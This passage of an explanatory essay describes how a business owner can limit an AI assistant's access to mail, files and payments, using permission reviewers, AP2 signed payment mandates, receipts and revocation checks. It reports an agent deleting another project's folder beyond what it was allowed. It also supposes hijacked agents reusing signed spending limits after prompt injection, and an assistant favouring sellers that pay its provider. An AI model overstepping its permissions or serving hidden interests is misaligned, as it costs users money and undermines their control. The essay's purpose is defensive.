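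A reviewer can also know that an action is normally safe without knowing whether Ruth agreed to it. Li and colleagues collected 50 work sessions, containing 1,435 actions, from six developers and replayed them through Claude Code's auto mode. They counted 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had allowed earlier. Auto mode stopped six of these, and ConLeash stopped 278. In one session, the developer had allowed work on one project, and the agent deleted a folder belonging to another.

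The comparison favours ConLeash because its designers defined the boundaries and built it to detect them. They acknowledge that auto mode is instead meant to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves. But the result is a good reason for Ruth to keep the card limit and the separate mailbox, even if she trusts the reviewer.

A reviewer might do better if it could predict the user's choices. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had just over 200 Americans train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tools. Software then predicted each participant's other decisions from their earlier ones and from those of similar people, and was right 85.1% of the time. But a program that always predicted yes would have been right about 69% of the time, because that share of the decisions were permissions.

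The software wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only about a quarter of the requests. It did badly with people whose choices were inconsistent. For one participant, who shared data freely for travel and health but not for shopping and finance, it was correct only 49% of the time.

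Even perfect predictions would copy people's mistakes, and only 3% of participants never shared more than the task needed. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. The experiment covered only data sharing, so it provides little evidence about payments or deletions. Software like this could reasonably suggest an answer to Ruth, but it shouldn't raise her limits for her.

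### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies are working on a way to attach a user's limits to a purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two signed documents, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means, and goes to the payment companies. PayPal describes an earlier version that used the names "cart mandate" and "intent mandate".

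If Ruth is present, she sees the finished order and signs it. If she wants the assistant to buy something while she is out, she signs a set of limits, such as one ticket for Friday, from one railway, for at most $60. She signs on a screen that no language model controls and confirms with something like a fingerprint. The assistant later signs the finished order with its own key and submits it with her limits. AP2 recommends that the limits expire as soon as the task allows. The sample limits in its documentation, for one pair of trainers at up to $200, are valid for an hour.

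| Who checks | What they receive | What they have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Checkout mandate | The order is the one the shop issued, and its contents fit the signed limits |
| Company that supplies the card details, and sometimes the card network | Payment mandate | The amount, payee and card fit the limits |
| Shop's payment processor | Card details or a token for this purchase | They are valid for this particular order |

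Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, ordinary code has to make these checks, even at a company that otherwise uses AI agents. The checks would have stopped Ruth's $70 train purchase. If the ticket had cost $45, the total with insurance would have been $57, which is under the $60 limit. A mandate that also listed the permitted items would still have ruled out the insurance, because the order may contain only those items.

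AP2's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so they treat the agent itself as a possible attacker and try to limit what it can spend. A hijacked agent could still use the same signed limits for two orders. AP2 forbids this, but it allows payment companies to reject the second order without requiring them to. If they accepted it, Ruth's $60 limit would allow $120 of purchases.

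In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what Ruth authorised, what the shop offered and what each company accepted. If she signed for $60 and the shop charged $70, she can show that somebody failed to make a required check. But if the assistant stayed within her limits but bought a ticket for the wrong train, the same documents would help the shop. AP2 supplies evidence, but the card networks and the law determine who pays. AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone has to keep the records.

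The signature may not prove that Ruth herself approved. She can sign with her own key, but AP2 also lets a trusted agent provider sign for her after she approves on its screen. The shop and the bank then rely on the provider's word that she approved.

### Getting a receipt

A receipt takes less than a minute to read and keeps a mistake from staying hidden for weeks, but it is no use if the assistant can delete it or is the only one to see it. Ruth therefore has the railway send its confirmations to her main mailbox, and her card issuer texts her about every purchase. She would still need this with AP2, which sends the shop's receipt to the agent, and the payment receipt to the agent and the payment companies. The agent or one of those companies would still have to show the receipts to Ruth.

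Ruth should also check the result, not just the message announcing it. Vuppala gives the example of an employee whose request for a dashboard has gone through but who still can't open it because of a licence problem. Similarly, Ruth can't tell from "Your booking is complete" that the ticket is for Friday, so she needs to open the ticket and check.

### Ending the access and checking that it ended

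Ruth's assistant needs a card for only a few minutes at a time, but its access normally lasts until somebody ends it. Companies often fail to end such access. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports a survey in which 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Delinea, which ran the survey, sells access-control software, so it benefits from alarming results. The report also notes that cancelling a credential may not end a session that is already open.

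Researchers have often neglected revocation too. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop computers, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but an old session still had access when they reopened it. Ruth can avoid this problem by connecting a folder of copies that she can delete.

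She ends the assistant's remaining access at the services themselves. She removes it from her mailbox's list of connected apps, cancels the card number and logs out any browser sessions it used. If it ever had wider permissions, she also looks for filters, forwarding addresses and scheduled tasks it may have left behind.

Then she tests the connection by emailing the enquiries mailbox an invented word, such as "marmalade-47", and asking the assistant what the latest message says. The message has to be new because the assistant might describe an old one from a saved copy. If the assistant finds the word, some credential still works. Some credentials last for several hours, so she tries again the next day with another word, and contacts the mail service if the assistant finds that too. If the assistant can't find the word, the connection has probably ended. All this takes about a quarter of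 an hour, and she will have to reconnect everything next season. An expiry date is more reliable because it works even if she forgets.

### Ruth's settings and her largest loss

Suppose Ruth originally gave her assistant full access to her laptop, with her bank's website open in the browser. Her account holds $10,000, and her credit card has $5,000 of unused credit.

| Access | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
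| Mail | Read, send and delete everything | Read one mailbox for enquiries |
| Files | The whole laptop | One folder with copies of current documents |
| Calendar | See and change everything | See when she is free or busy |
| Bank account | An open session, $10,000 | None |
| Card | $5,000 of credit, any shop | $60 per purchase and $200 in total, one railway, 30 days |
| Replies to clients | The assistant sends them | Ruth sends them |

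Ignoring refunds and overdrafts, the most that she could lose through payments is the sum of what the assistant can reach:

before: $10,000 + $5,000 = $15,000

after: $0 + $200 = $200

The most she can lose in payments is now one seventy-fifth of what it was, regardless of how closely she pays attention or how the model behaves. This reduction depends on the limit having an expiry date. If the $200 limit renewed every calendar month and nobody noticed a problem for 70 days, she could lose $800, because 70 days can include parts of four calendar months.

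Quotes are a risk as well as payments. Before the change, the assistant could have sent clients quotes from the old price list. If it had underquoted five clients by $600 each, she might have lost another $3,000, and nothing would have stopped it from offering even lower prices. Now she sends the quotes herself, so a wrong one goes out only if she misses the mistake.

The largest loss Ruth still risks is probably a job worth $4,800, which she could miss if the assistant leaves an enquiry out of its summary. A spending limit can't prevent that, but the assistant can't delete the message, so she can find it by looking through the subject lines once a week.

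### What Ruth can't supply herself

Ruth needed a second mailbox because her mail service doesn't offer a permission limited to reading new enquiries and preparing drafts. Only the service can add one. As Vuppala points out, an extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests already lets an app ask for one action on one resource. Banks could also give agents their own logins with a spending limit, as Wells Fargo already does for human helpers. Services would have to build and explain more options, and a company with its own assistant may be reluctant to make a competitor's assistant safer to use.

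Most people won't spend much time setting up these controls, so the defaults will decide how much protection they get. A provider could start every connection as read-only, end it after 30 days, ask before irreversible actions and tell users whenever a model has approved something for them. The first provider to do this might lose customers to a competitor that interrupts users less, so a regulator may have to set a minimum standard for all providers.

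Providers and services have to work together to produce readable records. A monthly statement could list what the agent read, sent and bought, and which permission covered each action. AP2's documentation says an automatic way to retrieve a checkout mandate would be very useful, but the current version doesn't include one.

Ruth also can't test her assistant's defences against planted emails, but an independent laboratory could if the provider gave it access. According to Bengio and colleagues, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers need stronger incentives to use them.

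Insurance could supply some of that incentive. If one user in 1,000 suffered the largest possible payment loss in a year, covering those losses would cost $15 per user without limits and 20 cents with limits like Ruth's, not counting the insurer's own costs. Insurers would therefore have a clear reason to demand spending limits, which would give providers a reason to offer them.

Insurance wouldn't help if the assistant favoured sellers that paid its provider. If it regularly bought Ruth a $58 ticket when another railway charged $45, she would lose $13 a trip even though every purchase was within her limit and every receipt looked correct. She would have a claim for that money only if the provider owed her a duty of loyalty, under its contract or a law.
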